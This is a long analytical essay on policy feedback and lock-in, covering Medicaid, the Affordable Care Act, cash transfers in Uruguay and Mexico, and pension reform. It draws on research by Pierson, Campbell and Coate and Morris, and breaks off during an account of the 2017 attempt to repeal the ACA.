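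In Missouri, the cuts seem to have changed how politicians behaved. Blunt had opposed cutting eligibility during his campaign, then reversed himself after the election. The cuts were unpopular and hurt his approval ratings. By early 2008, polls suggested he would lose to a Democrat who was promising to restore coverage, and he announced he would not run again. Republican state legislators from hard-hit areas were more likely to retire, and in 2006 their party left more seats there uncontested. Democrats gained votes in those areas that year, but the gain disappears once Kogan accounts for who was running. Fear of voters may therefore influence politicians in ways that election results don't show.

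Tennessee had first extended coverage to these people in 1994, so Kogan could compare how voters responded to the expansion and to its withdrawal. Democratic candidates for governor seem to have gained slightly in counties where more people benefited, but that gain could be due to chance. Their later loss was larger. Taken at face value, this means the Democrats would have done better never to expand the program than to expand it and then withdraw the expansion. Loss aversion predicts this result, which gives governments a reason to be wary of starting a benefit they might have to stop. Officials in some Republican states gave this reason for refusing the Medicaid expansion.

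Tennessee's program, TennCare, had been running for over ten years, and its members had no reason to expect it to end on a particular date. Kogan doubts that voters would react the same way when a benefit that was temporary from the start expires, such as the larger child tax credit that Congress created in 2021 and let lapse that December.

### Cash transfers in Uruguay and Mexico

Uruguay ran a program of that kind, known as PANES. A left-wing coalition that took office in March 2005, after a severe economic crisis, introduced it as a cash transfer for the poorest households that would run only until December 2007. It paid about $70 a month, more than half of the average applicant household's reported previous income. Almost one household in ten received it, and the government publicised it heavily.

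Officials gave each applicant household a score based on a survey of its circumstances, and only households below a cutoff got the money. Households just below the cutoff were almost identical to those just above it, so a sharp difference between them is probably due to the transfer. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) used interviews with both groups about 18 months into the program and again the following year. The version published in 2011 reports that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the government to its predecessor. The difference persisted after the payments stopped.

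Manacorda and colleagues suggest that poor voters know little about politicians' real priorities and took the transfer as evidence that this government cared about people like them. The researchers could not rule out that recipients were simply grateful. Either way, the government ended a generous benefit on the date it had announced and kept the recipients' goodwill. This is encouraging for provisional adoption, but the government was also expanding its family allowances as PANES ended, which reduced the loss for many families. Also, people who like a government will not necessarily fight for one of its programs.

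Results from Mexico give less support to the idea that benefits win votes. Progresa, launched in 1997, paid poor families who kept their children in school and took them to clinics, and the government chose at random which villages would join first. In *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, De La O (2013) reported that turnout and the governing party's vote share in the 2000 presidential election were higher where families had enrolled early. In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) reanalysed the evidence with corrected data and found no effect on support for the governing party. They also found none in their own very large randomised experiment on Mexico's public health insurance program.

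Traceability may explain the difference between the two countries. The Mexican programs followed fixed rules that gave politicians no discretion, and the major parties had supported them, so recipients had no particular party to thank. In Uruguay, a new government had set up the program within weeks of taking office. However, the Uruguayan evidence comes from asking people which government they preferred, whereas the Mexican evidence comes from election results. People can tell an interviewer that they like a government and still vote as they always have, or not vote.

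### Opinion among everyone else

Recipients are usually a minority, so a program's survival also depends on what other people think of it. Sances and Clinton report in *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections* that the Medicaid expansion made respondents 1.5 percentage points more positive about the Affordable Care Act and 2.2 points less likely to support its repeal. They could detect such small changes because they had almost 300,000 survey responses. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's account of their research, only political independents changed their minds.

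Some scholars of public opinion expect the opposite feedback, with the public responding like a thermostat. When the government spends more on something, people feel less need for further spending, and when it spends less, they want more. Surveys from 21 rich countries in 1996 and 2006 show mixed results. People were less keen to increase unemployment benefits where governments had spent more on them, but keener to spend more on education where total social spending had been higher. Pension spending had no clear relationship with demand for more of it.

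Someone who thinks unemployment benefits are high enough may still object to cutting them. The surveys measured only whether people wanted more or less spending, so they provide little evidence of how hard anyone would fight to keep existing programs. The thermostat can even protect a program. As the model predicts, Pierson found that support for social spending recovered as soon as serious cuts looked likely.

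Opinion may also adjust to cuts after they take effect. Breznau (2017), in *Positive Returns and Equilibrium*, modelled public opinion and social policy as influencing each other at the same time and concluded that the self-reinforcing process Pierson described for growing welfare states can also apply to shrinking ones. If so, a government that enacts a cut may face less demand to restore the benefit than it feared.

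### How much protection votes provide

New recipients' extra votes provide very little protection on their own. In a state where a tenth of adults gained Medicaid, Oregon's estimate would mean extra votes from about 0.25 percent of adults in a single election. Voters angry about losing a benefit seem to matter more than voters grateful for gaining one, at least when the loss is sudden and the politician responsible is on the ballot. Tennessee met both conditions, and the governor still won easily. A cut that takes effect slowly, or after the politician responsible has left office, should lose politicians fewer votes.

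Pensioners give Social Security much stronger protection, because they are numerous, organised and reliable voters. The next big test will be the shortfall in the program's trust fund, likely in the early 2030s. Douglas Arnold, whose tests of visibility and traceability Pierson borrowed, predicted in 2022 that Congress would protect most pensioners from large cuts, even though many wealthy donors would prefer otherwise. But Social Security took decades to build this support. A new program reviewed after two or three years will probably have few such voters behind it, unless it serves people who were already organised.

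Medicaid's low-income recipients have few of these advantages, yet the program now covers about a quarter of Americans and has survived repeated attempts to cap its funding. Better-off families also use it to pay for nursing homes and for the care of disabled children, and disability activists campaigned hard against past cuts. The evidence that these groups were decisive is mostly anecdotal, however, and Campbell attributes the program's survival mainly to the hospitals and state governments that depend on its money.

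## How hospitals, suppliers and state governments come to depend on a program

Hospitals and state governments have political advantages that most people on Medicaid lack. They employ staff to follow bills and budgets, lobby between elections as well as before them, and can calculate what a cut would cost them. Elite feedback begins when a policy gives organisations like these something to lose. Sometimes the policy also helps create the organisation, funds it, gives it a say in decisions, or makes officials depend on its knowledge.

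### Organisations that programs helped to build

At first, Congress paid Civil War pensions only to Union soldiers disabled by the war and to the families of the dead. In 1879 it allowed veterans who proved an old war injury to collect a lump sum for all the payments they had missed since leaving the army. The main veterans' organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, then grew from about 45,000 members to about 400,000 by 1890. That year Congress granted a pension to almost any Union veteran who could no longer do manual work, whatever the cause. By 1893 pensions took up about two fifths of federal spending.

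These dates fit Skocpol's argument that the pensions helped to organise the veterans. But veterans were also ageing, and American fraternal societies of all kinds were growing, so pensions were probably only part of the reason they organised. The program's suppliers included lawyers known as claims agents, who filed applications for a fee. One of the biggest, George Lemon, published a newspaper for veterans that campaigned for better pensions.

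AARP shows how an organisation can benefit from a program's faults. Its founder, a retired headteacher called Ethel Percy Andrus, began by looking for an insurer willing to cover retired teachers. Pierson thinks the poor public coverage that made such insurance attractive is one reason no other country has a comparable lobby for older people. AARP's income does not determine its political positions, however. It now sells policies that fill Medicare's gaps, which could give it a reason to defend Medicare but oppose making it more complete, but in 1988 it backed a law that would have filled many of those gaps.

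An organisation that a policy strengthens may oppose the government's other aims. The American Farm Bureau Federation grew out of county groups that farmers formed to work with government-funded farming advisers. In the 1930s, Roosevelt's farm programs brought together big southern cotton growers and the better-off corn and wheat farmers of the Midwest. The Farm Bureau became powerful in Congress, where it often joined conservatives against Roosevelt's urban allies. In Sweden, by contrast, the Social Democrats supported farm prices without limiting production, which appealed to small farmers and helped hold together an alliance of farmers and workers.

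Pierson expects such effects to be largest where few organisations exist yet. Starting one is expensive, and people prefer to join one that already works, so a small early advantage tends to grow. In the early 1960s, for example, the US government encouraged states to set up commissions on the status of women. The commissions were weak, but they paid for activists to keep in touch when the women's movement had few organisations of its own. A policy in a new field could therefore leave a lobby behind even if it ran only a few years.

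### What a state loses by saving a dollar

Medicaid's strongest defence comes from how it is funded. Each state runs its own program, and the federal government pays a fixed share of the state's spending, without an upper limit. For most enrollees that share is at least 50 percent and is higher in poorer states, reaching 77 percent in fiscal year 2026, according to KFF. For adults covered by the Affordable Care Act's expansion, the federal government paid the whole cost at first and now pays 90 percent in every state.

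If the federal government pays a share *f* of each dollar of care, the state pays 1 − *f*. To save one dollar of its own, the state has to cut 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) dollars of care, and it loses *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) dollars of federal money.

| Federal share | Where it applies | Care cut to save the state $1 | Federal money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Ordinary Medicaid in the richest states | $2.00 | $1.00 |
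| 76.9 percent | Ordinary Medicaid in Mississippi | $4.33 | $3.33 |
| 90 percent | The expansion, in every state | $10.00 | $9.00 |

A state that needs to save $100 million must cut $200 million of care at a 50 percent match, losing $100 million in federal funds. At the expansion's 90 percent match, it must cut $1 billion of care and lose $900 million in federal funds, most of which would have gone to hospitals, clinics and pharmacies in the state. The federal government saves that $900 million, but a state with 2 percent of the country's taxpayers can expect only about $18 million of it back through lower federal taxes or borrowing.

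The calculation depends on the match having no upper limit. In 1995 and 2003, Republicans in Washington proposed replacing it with a block grant, a fixed sum that a state receives no matter how much it spends. Under a block grant, a state that cuts a dollar of care keeps the whole dollar. Campbell counts the defeat of both proposals as evidence of Medicaid's strength. If either had passed, state governments would have had much less reason to defend the program.

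Most states with Republican governors sued over the Affordable Care Act as soon as it passed. Republican governors in Nevada, Arizona and Ohio still expanded Medicaid, and in Arkansas, Kentucky and Massachusetts, Republicans who succeeded Democrats kept the expansion. They included Kentucky's Matt Bevin, who had talked of ending it when he began his campaign in 2015. In North Carolina, which adopted the expansion in 2023, Republican supporters told fellow legislators that the state was losing more than $500 million a month without it, and described the people who would gain as farmers, veterans and the middle class.

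### Why hospitals defend rates they complain about

Hospitals have complained for decades that Medicaid pays too little, but they have also fought attempts to cut it, including the repeal bills of 2017. Federal law requires hospital emergency departments to treat people in an emergency whether or not they can pay, and without Medicaid, many patients' bills would go unpaid.

Suppose a hospital stay costs $10,000 on average. Of this, $4,000 pays for drugs, supplies and extra staff time, and $6,000 is the patient's share of the building, equipment and permanent staff, which the hospital must pay for anyway. If Medicaid pays $8,000, the hospital can truthfully say that it loses $2,000 on the stay. But if the same patient arrives without insurance and pays nothing, the hospital is $8,000 worse off than with Medicaid. Even if the patient never comes, the hospital is $4,000 worse off, because it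 loses the $8,000 payment and avoids only $4,000 in costs.

Rural hospitals and those that treat many poor patients have the most to lose, and some might close without Medicaid. Every congressional and state legislative district has hospitals, nursing homes or clinics, so almost every legislator hears from a local employer when a cut is discussed. Officials also need to know which services would close and how many jobs would be lost, and hospitals have much of that information. Pierson notes that scholars of regulation have found the same pattern in other fields, where an industry gains influence over a policy because the government needs its information and skilled staff to make the policy work.

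Many states have made hospitals more dependent on Medicaid by taxing them. Suppose the federal government pays half of a state's Medicaid costs, and the state collects $50 million from its hospitals to spend on higher Medicaid payments to them. The federal government adds $50 million, so the hospitals get back $100 million and the state spends nothing from its general budget. Hospitals with few Medicaid patients may lose money, but hospitals as a group gain, so they often support the tax. Despite this support, the 2025 budget law tightened the rules on these taxes and will reduce federal payments for hospital services in at least 37 states, according to News From The States' *Medicaid changes to reduce payments for hospital services* (2026).

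### Officials, data systems and contractors

A program also leaves the government with offices and skills that it can use again, as Sweden did with its public works in the Depression. By contrast, the US federal government had done little to explore for oil or produce it before the oil crises of the 1970s, so when officials wanted to intervene, they lacked the knowledge and the managers.

Pierson doubted that this effect was general. Countries mostly acquired competent civil services for other reasons, such as preparing for war, and a good administrator can move from one program to another. He expected feedback to matter where a policy is so complex or intrusive that officials need specialised skills to run it.

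State governments seem to come to depend on Medicaid. To run it, a state has to check the incomes of hundreds of thousands of people, set prices for thousands of services and pay millions of claims. The federal government covers up to 90 percent of the cost of building the computer systems for this work and up to 75 percent of the cost of running them. A state that closed its program would lose experienced staff as well as money, and would have to rebuild much of the system if a later government wanted the program back.

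Private companies do much of the work of running Medicaid. About three quarters of people on Medicaid belong to plans run by private insurers, which usually receive a fixed monthly sum for each member, so a cut in enrolment directly reduces their revenue. Firms that build and maintain eligibility systems, by contrast, can earn money from a cut as well as from an expansion, because they gain from complicated rules whether or not those rules help patients. A new work requirement, for example, needs software to record people's hours.

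A government that has lost the ability to do such work, or never had it, may find it hard to change suppliers or even to judge a supplier's advice. The same problem could arise with AI vendors. It is uncertain how much this dependence protects a program from repeal. Insurers and contractors have interests that are easy to identify, but they usually lobby on the same side as hospitals when coverage is at stake, so it is hard to tell whose lobbying was decisive.

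### Whether organised interests matter more than voters

Medicaid's effects on voters were small and brief, which is part of why Campbell concludes that the program owes its survival more to elite feedback than to mass feedback. Elite pressure is more constant, because the federal match affects every state budget every year and hospitals lobby whether or not an election is near. Hospitals also know that a government program is paying them, which recipients of many of the tax breaks and subsidies that Mettler studied often didn't realize.

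Elite feedback has not been tested as strictly as mass feedback, though. Researchers measured the effect on voters with a lottery and with comparisons across state borders, methods that can show that an effect is small. No one has assigned match rates to states at random. The case for elite feedback rests on what states did, what legislators said and who lobbied them, and it is partly an argument by elimination. Campbell also points out that surveys usually ask about the Affordable Care Act as a whole and that most studies of participation look only at turnout among poor recipients. Researchers may have missed some mass feedback in groups that few have studied, such as the parents of disabled children.

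Ballot initiatives are hard to explain by the influence of elites alone. Nine states whose politicians had refused Medicaid expansion allowed citizens to put it to a vote, and voters in seven of them approved it. Politicians can also influence voters. When Republican governors announced support for expansion, Republican members of the public became modestly more favourable to the Affordable Care Act.

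South Dakota's latest vote shows how closely the two can work together. Voters there wrote the expansion into the state constitution in 2022. In November 2026 they voted on Amendment I, which would have removed the requirement to keep the expansion if the federal share of its cost fell below 90 percent. The legislature had put the amendment on the ballot (Wetsch, *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass*, 2026). The president of the state's nurses' association led the campaign against it (Dakota Free Press, *Health Care Lobbyists to Legislature*, 2026). Nearly 56 percent voted no (KOTA Radio, *Statewide Amendment Results*, 2026), on the same day that Republicans won the statewide offices. The case supports Campbell's suggestion that researchers study the two kinds of feedback together, since health care organisations led the campaign and ordinary voters provided the majority.

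### States that refused and states with an exit

The ten states that still refuse the expansion, including Texas, Florida and Mississippi, had already refused it when Campbell wrote. The federal government would pay nine dollars for every dollar they spent on expansion, and their hospitals want the money, but these two pressures have clearly not been enough. Campbell attributes much of the resistance to Medicaid's image as welfare and to race. States with larger Black populations have been less likely to expand, and their decisions have followed the preferences of white residents more closely than those of others. The 2025 law also ended a temporary bonus for states that newly expand.

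No state that has implemented Medicaid expansion has repealed it. A state that withdraws gives up the same nine-to-one federal match as a state that never joins, so the match alone cannot explain why refusing has been so much easier than leaving. Part of the reason is that the states that joined were more favorable to expansion from the start. But Kentucky and Arkansas kept it under governors who probably would not have begun it, which suggests that it survived because patients and hospitals already depended on the money. In Idaho, a panel of legislators suggested repeal in December 2025. The governor opposed pulling back, according to Becker's *7 Medicaid expansion updates in 2026* (2026), and a repeal bill died in the legislature the following spring.

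Hospitals and federal matching funds seem to protect Medicaid's existence better than they protect any one person's coverage, since states that keep the program can still remove people from it. During the pandemic, the federal government required states to keep everyone enrolled, and the number of people on Medicaid rose from 71 million to more than 94 million. After the requirement ended in April 2023, more than 6.4 million people lost coverage by mid-September. Many no longer qualified, but others lost coverage because of paperwork. Campbell calculates that states with Republican legislatures removed an average of 43 percent of the people whose cases they reviewed by October, compared with 31 percent in states with Democratic legislatures.

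Thirteen states have trigger laws that apply if the federal government cuts its 90 percent share of Medicaid expansion costs. If a state's expansion costs $1 billion a year, the state pays $100 million at the 90 percent rate, but it would owe $500 million if the federal share fell to 50 percent. According to the insurance guide *Which states have trigger laws to automatically end Medicaid expansion*, such a cut would end expansion in ten of the 13 states and require officials in Iowa, Idaho and New Mexico to review it. Arizona's law takes effect only if the federal share falls below 80 percent. Illinois would have about three months to end coverage, and Arkansas would have 120 days. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *How would changes to federal Medicaid expansion funding impact people* (2025) argues that a federal cap on spending per person could trigger Virginia's law even if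 Congress left the 90 percent rate alone.

With a trigger, coverage ends by default if the federal match falls, so state politicians can let it end without voting to take it from anyone, and can blame Congress. Triggers may also make Congress more careful, since members from states that have them can predict the consequences of a lower match. In 2025 House Republicans considered reducing the expansion's match to each state's ordinary rate but left it out of the final law. After the threat appeared, Ohio added a trigger in 2025, while Utah changed its own in 2026 so that the expansion would last until after the next legislative session, and required officials to plan for possibly keeping it.

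If the federal match fell far enough to activate all the automatic triggers, more than 3 million people would lose Medicaid. KFF expected other states would probably drop the expansion too, because few could replace the federal money. The strongest elite support for the expansion therefore depends on a single percentage in federal law, which Congress could lower through reconciliation.

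## How private commitments make a policy costly to undo

If Congress lowered the federal share of the Medicaid expansion's costs, hospitals and governors would fight to restore it. Some policies would be costly to undo even if nobody lobbied for them, because people retire, move house, train for a job or build a factory on the assumption that a policy will last. If the policy ends, a retired bus driver can't easily get the old job back, and the factory may be worth little more than its land.

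This lock-in affects people who never wanted the policy as well as those who gained from it. An economist who thinks Congress should never have created the tax deduction for mortgage interest may still have paid more for a house because of it. Abolishing the deduction would probably lower the house's price, so the economist would lose money along with the deduction's supporters.

### Arthur's four conditions

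Brian Arthur argues that an inferior technology can stay dominant because some technologies become more attractive as more people use them. Four conditions make this likely. Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that all four are common in politics. The last column of the table applies them to a state pension.

| Condition | In technology | In a state pension |
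|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | Once a firm has paid for a factory, each extra unit is cheap to make | Once the government has a record of every worker's earnings, it can run the scheme for another year at little cost |
| Learning | Makers and users improve with practice | Employers, advisers and officials learn the rules |
| Coordination | More drivers attract more garages and filling stations, which make cars more useful | Employers design company pensions to fit around the state pension |
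| Adaptive expectations | Buyers avoid a product that they expect to die out | Workers save less because they expect the state to pay |

The economic historian Douglass North extended the argument from technology to institutions, the rules that people in a society have to work within. In North's example, if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Pierson observed that public policies are also rules in this sense. One of North's main cases, the Northwest Ordinance, was a specific law that set out how the early United States would govern and settle its western lands.

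Pierson expected lock-in to be strongest where a policy lasts a long time, people make large investments they can't easily reverse, and each person's choice depends on what others choose. Transport, housing and communications fit this description well. By the same reasoning, a cash grant that families spend on food as it arrives should produce little lock-in. That may be one reason Uruguay could end PANES on the announced date.

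In such processes, early events matter much more than later ones. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the share of red balls rises from 50 to 67 percent, so red is twice as likely as black on the next draw. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. The final mix could be almost anything, but the early draws largely determine it. If a policy develops in this way, a government will find it much easier to change course in the first few years than later.

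### Paying for two pensions

Pensions are Pierson's main example of lock-in without physical infrastructure. In a pay-as-you-go system, the government uses today's workers' contributions to pay today's pensioners instead of saving them for the workers' own retirement.

Suppose there are three workers for every pensioner and the pension is $15,000 a year, so each worker pays $5,000. Suppose also that someone starting work today could build up an equally good private pension by saving $4,000 a year, which is $1,000 cheaper. If the government lets workers stop contributing, it has no money for people who have already retired. Keeping its promise to them creates the double-payment problem, in which the new worker pays $5,000 for their pensions and also saves $4,000, a total of $9,000 a year. The $5,000 would shrink over several decades as people with rights under the old system died, so the full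 saving of $1,000 a year would go to workers who are still children or not yet born.

The government could instead borrow the money to keep its old promises, but later taxpayers would pay the interest. It could also cut retirees' pensions, but retirees are too old to start saving again.

The problem is much smaller in a young system. Suppose people earn a full pension over 40 years and the system has been running for only eight. A new pensioner has earned a fifth of the full amount, or $3,000, so each of the three workers funding it pays $1,000. If the government closed the system now, a new worker would pay about $5,000 in all, roughly what the state pension would have cost once it matured.

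Social Security had paid pensions out of current contributions since 1939, so it was a mature system by the time Reagan took office. Pierson thought double payment made any major privatisation "unthinkable" for the Reagan administration, although two conservative think tanks published proposals for it. Thatcher faced a newer system, because power in Britain had changed hands so often in the 1960s and 1970s that no earnings-related pension had time to mature. A Labour plan of 1969 was still going through Parliament when the Conservatives won the next election. SERPS, the supplementary pension that Thatcher tried to abolish, had started only in 1978.

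As Disney, Emmerson and Smith explain, employers and workers could also "contract out" of SERPS. They then paid a lower payroll tax, and the workers got part of their pension from a private fund. Thatcher's government encouraged more people to do this. For those who stayed in SERPS, it cut the pension from 25 to 20 percent of qualifying earnings and based it on average earnings over a whole working life instead of the best 20 years.

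Britain's State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS) was expensive to shrink even though it was young. The state lost payroll tax as soon as a worker left for a private pension, but saved on that worker's state pension only years later. In *"Policy Feedbacks" and Political Change*, Pierson (1992) cites an official estimate that by 1993 the reform would have cost £5.9 billion more in lost revenue than it had saved on SERPS. Workers who took private pensions also made long-term commitments. In *Retrenchment in a core sector*, the pensions chapter of his 1994 book, Pierson judged the reform "probably irreversible."

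Pierson argued that the effects of lock-in can be seen only by comparison with a case that lacks it, and Britain is one. But Britain also differed from the United States in other ways that favoured Thatcher. In 1980 the state pension replaced 66 percent of a retired couple's earlier earnings in the United States but only 47 percent in Britain, so Americans had more to defend. British pensioners had a much weaker lobby, and Thatcher could count on a majority in Parliament. Double payment probably held Reagan back, but this comparison can't show how much. At least 28 countries have replaced all or part of a pay-as-you-go system with one based on savings, so double payment is not an absolute barrier.

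### How adapting to a subsidy raises its value

In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999) propose a mechanism by which a bad policy can survive even if its beneficiaries are no better organised than before. They find the common explanation, that beneficiaries organise to defend the policy, incomplete. Farmers who are organised well enough to keep a subsidy were presumably organised well enough to get it in the first place, so the fact that they already have it does not explain why it survives. Sometimes, though, the policy itself helped to build the organisation, as Civil War pensions probably did.

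Suppose a subsidy would bring the firms in a sector 9, but only after they spend 5 on equipment that is useless without the subsidy. Before they buy the equipment, the subsidy is worth 4 to them. It costs everyone else 6. If each side would spend up to its full stake to get its way, the opponents win by 6 to 4. Now suppose the government adopts the subsidy anyway, perhaps as a trial, and the firms buy the equipment just before the benefits begin. Losing the subsidy would now cost them 9, because they can't recover the 5. They will outbid their opponents by 9 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about the subsidy.

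An honest review at this point would also recommend keeping the subsidy, because ending it would cost the firms 9 and save everyone else 6, leaving the country as a whole 3 worse off. Yet adopting it was a mistake, because the firms' gain of 9 is less than the 11 that they and everyone else spend in total. A review that looks only at future costs and benefits can therefore recommend keeping a policy that should never have been adopted. To judge whether a trial was worthwhile, a government also has to count what people spent on adapting to it.

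Coate and Morris's formal model has a firm, the citizens, a politician in office and a challenger. In each of two periods, the firm offers the politician a payment for enacting a subsidy that favours sector B, the politician decides, and the firm then chooses whether to operate in sector A or sector B. Between periods, the citizens vote on whether to keep the politician. Both politicians care about the country's total wealth and about payments to themselves. The citizens can't offer payments, because each of them loses too little from the subsidy to make organising worthwhile.

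Suppose the firm earns 10 in sector A. In sector B it earns 15 with the subsidy and 5 without it, and each move between sectors costs 2. When the firm is in B, the subsidy costs citizens 13 per period. Suppose also that politicians value a dollar for themselves as much as a dollar for the country. The table shows the choice in the second period.

| | Firm is still in A | Firm has moved to B |
|---|---|---|
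| Its profit with the subsidy | 15 − 2 = 13 | 15 |
| Its profit without the subsidy | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| The most it would pay for the subsidy | 3 | 7 |
| The country's loss from the subsidy, which the payment must match | 10 | 6 |
| Result | No subsidy | Subsidy |

Suppose a firm earns *g* more in sector B with the subsidy than in sector A, and each move between sectors costs *s*. The firm will pay up to *g* − *s* for the subsidy before it moves and up to *g* + *s* afterwards. The difference is 2*s* because the firm has already paid to get in and would have to pay again to get out. The politician also needs a smaller payment after the move, because the firm's moving costs are part of the country's wealth.

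With these numbers, the firm operates in sector B in the first period only if the subsidy is in force. The subsidy therefore exists in the second period if and only if it existed in the first. Unlike in the simpler example, the subsidy makes the country poorer in both cases. The effect disappears if moving costs nothing.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. If the citizens could lobby as well as the firm, politicians would never enact a subsidy that reduced total wealth. With several firms, each might wait for the others to pay, and the subsidy could lapse. The politicians must also be partly corruptible. They would always refuse the subsidy if they cared only about the country and always accept it if they cared only about money, whatever had happened earlier.

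### Why people have to believe the end date

In the model, a subsidy that would benefit everyone if it lasted one period can leave the citizens worse off because it will be extended. Suppose that in the first period only, the citizens gain 15 from having the firm in sector B, perhaps because it trains workers for a new industry. With a one-period subsidy, the citizens would gain 15 and pay 13. The firm would earn 21 over the two periods, after paying to move there and back, compared with 20 if it never moved. But everyone can see that once it has moved, the firm will pay to keep the subsidy. The citizens would then pay 26 for a gain of 15.

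A politician who expects to lose office for introducing the subsidy therefore won't do so, and the country misses the benefit. Coate and Morris call this a political failure. It happens because today's politician can't bind the next one to let the subsidy end. A firm end date would solve the problem if people believed it would be kept.

People decide how much to invest in adapting to a policy based on how long they expect it to last, regardless of its legal duration. Suppose adapting to a subsidy costs a firm 5 and then earns it 1 a year for as long as the subsidy continues. Ignoring interest, adapting pays only if the firm expects the subsidy to last more than five years. If the government announces a two-year trial and the firm is sure the subsidy will end then, the firm does not adapt and loses nothing when the trial is over.

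If the firm thinks there is a probability *p* that the government will renew the subsidy for another ten years, its expected gain from adapting is 2 + 10*p*, which exceeds the cost of 5 once *p* is above 0.3. The firm will therefore adapt even if it thinks the trial will probably end on time. To prevent this, the government has to convince firms that the trial has at least a 70 percent chance of ending on time. Adaptation is even harder to prevent in a long trial, because after five years the firm has recovered its costs whether or not the government renews the subsidy.

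These expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose there are many such firms, and renewal would cost other people 7 per firm. If most firms expected the subsidy to end and did not adapt, renewal is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to each firm, which is less than 7, so the opponents should win. If most firms expected renewal and adapted, it is worth 10 to each, and the firms should win. This is an example of Arthur's condition of adaptive expectations, so a government's record of ending policies on time could affect whether it can do so again.

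However, a believable end date can make a trial less informative. If firms don't adapt during the trial, the government learns how they respond to a temporary subsidy, which may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a permanent one. The government can reduce this problem by helping people adapt in ways they can undo. Firms might lease equipment that has other uses, for example, or employers might hold jobs open for people who join a training scheme.

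Lock-in can also help to remove a bad policy or protect a good one. Coate and Morris consider a lender such as the World Bank offering a country a loan on condition that it suspends a wasteful subsidy for one period. A subsidised firm moves out of the sector while the condition applies. Afterwards it would have to pay to move back, so it no longer offers enough to have the subsidy restored. Temporary outside pressure can therefore have a permanent effect. The economist Dani Rodrik had similarly argued that economic reforms should be more likely to survive if private firms respond quickly by investing.

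### Telling lock-in from approval

The best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it had survived because the industry standardised on it early, even though more efficient layouts soon appeared. Critics deny that the better technology lost in this and several other famous cases. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis added in 1995 that a choice is not inefficient if nobody could have known better at the time. They also thought investors would usually back a technology with better long-term prospects, since patents and capital markets let them profit from it.

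Pierson replies that little of this carries over to politics. Nobody can patent a better pension law and take customers from the old one. Politicians think about the next election, and voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result. These are good reasons to expect bad policies to last longer than bad products, but they are not evidence that any particular policy lasts because of lock-in. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that scholars now apply the idea to almost any process where someone can claim to find increasing returns.

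Policies can last for decades without lock-in. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2023), tracked more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Each vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, so the narrow winners were probably much like the narrow losers. A century later, just under 80 percent of the winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the losers. Many losers passed within the first few decades, and then the gap stopped closing.

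Freitas-Groff found no evidence that the policies had built their own support or that people had changed their minds about them. The best explanation was that people stopped paying attention after the referendum. Consistent with this, policies that affected more people or received more news coverage beforehand were less persistent. Lock-in could still matter for particular programs, since there were few referendums on any one policy. But these results suggest that we can't safely infer lock-in from a law's age alone.

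Better evidence would come from comparing policies that are equally popular but need different amounts of adaptation. Coate and Morris's theory predicts that policies will last longer where people have invested more in them, but other explanations don't require any investment. In Raquel Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters reject a reform they would have kept once it was adopted, because they can't tell beforehand who will gain. Loss aversion could also make people defend a benefit they had spent nothing adapting to.

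Investments also wear out, which suggests another test. If firms defend a subsidy because of the equipment they bought for it, their resistance to losing it should weaken as the equipment nears the end of its life and recover after they replace it. Firms that only want the money would have no reason to follow that cycle.

Researchers could also ask people whether they would introduce a policy today if it didn't exist, and whether they would end it now. Someone who approves of the policy would both introduce it and keep it, while someone who is locked in would keep it but not introduce it. Loss aversion can also make people want to keep a policy they wouldn't introduce, so the survey would have to record how much each person had spent on adapting.

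## Why the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act failed in 2017

The Affordable Care Act had been paying for people's insurance for only three years when Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress in January 2017. Few people had yet made long-term plans around it, so lock-in was probably weak. By the end of 2016, the Republican-led House had also voted more than 60 times to repeal all or part of the law, according to *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* (Béland, Rocco and Waddan, 2019). Those votes could not change the law while Obama was president, but they gave anyone deciding how far to rely on it reason to doubt that it would last.

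### From the House bill to Graham–Cassidy

House leaders published their bill, the American Health Care Act, in March 2017. It would have ended the Medicaid expansion, changed the tax credits for private insurance and capped federal spending per person in the rest of Medicaid. Fortune (2017) reported that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, expected the bill to leave 24 million fewer people insured by 2026. The Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, refused to support the bill until leaders agreed to weaken more of the Affordable Care Act's insurance rules. Leaders then won over moderates by promising that the bill would never become law.

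The House passed the repeal bill on 4 May by 217 votes to 213, before the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had assessed the final version, according to PBS. If two supporters had voted against it, the bill would have failed on a tie. Later that month, CBO estimated that the bill would leave 51 million people under 65 uninsured in 2026, compared with 28 million under existing law.

Republicans held 52 of the 100 Senate seats, so they could lose two votes and still pass a bill if Vice President Mike Pence broke the tie. Their leader, Mitch McConnell, first proposed the Better Care Reconciliation Act, which resembled the House bill. In mid-July two more conservative senators came out against it, and McConnell conceded that he did not have 50 votes for a replacement. He continued anyway, and on 25 July the Senate split evenly on whether to open debate. Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski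 of Alaska voted no with the Democrats, and Pence broke the tie. Over the next four days the Senate rejected three bills.

| Bill | Medicaid expansion and tax credits | Vote in 2017 | Extra uninsured people by 2026 (CBO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Health Care Act | Ended the expansion, changed the credits | House, 4 May: passed 217–213 | 23 million |
| Better Care Reconciliation Act | Ended the expansion, changed the credits | Senate, 25 July: failed 43–57 | 22 million |
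| Obamacare Repeal Reconciliation Act ("partial repeal") | Ended both, with no replacement | Senate, 26 July: failed 45–55 | 32 million |
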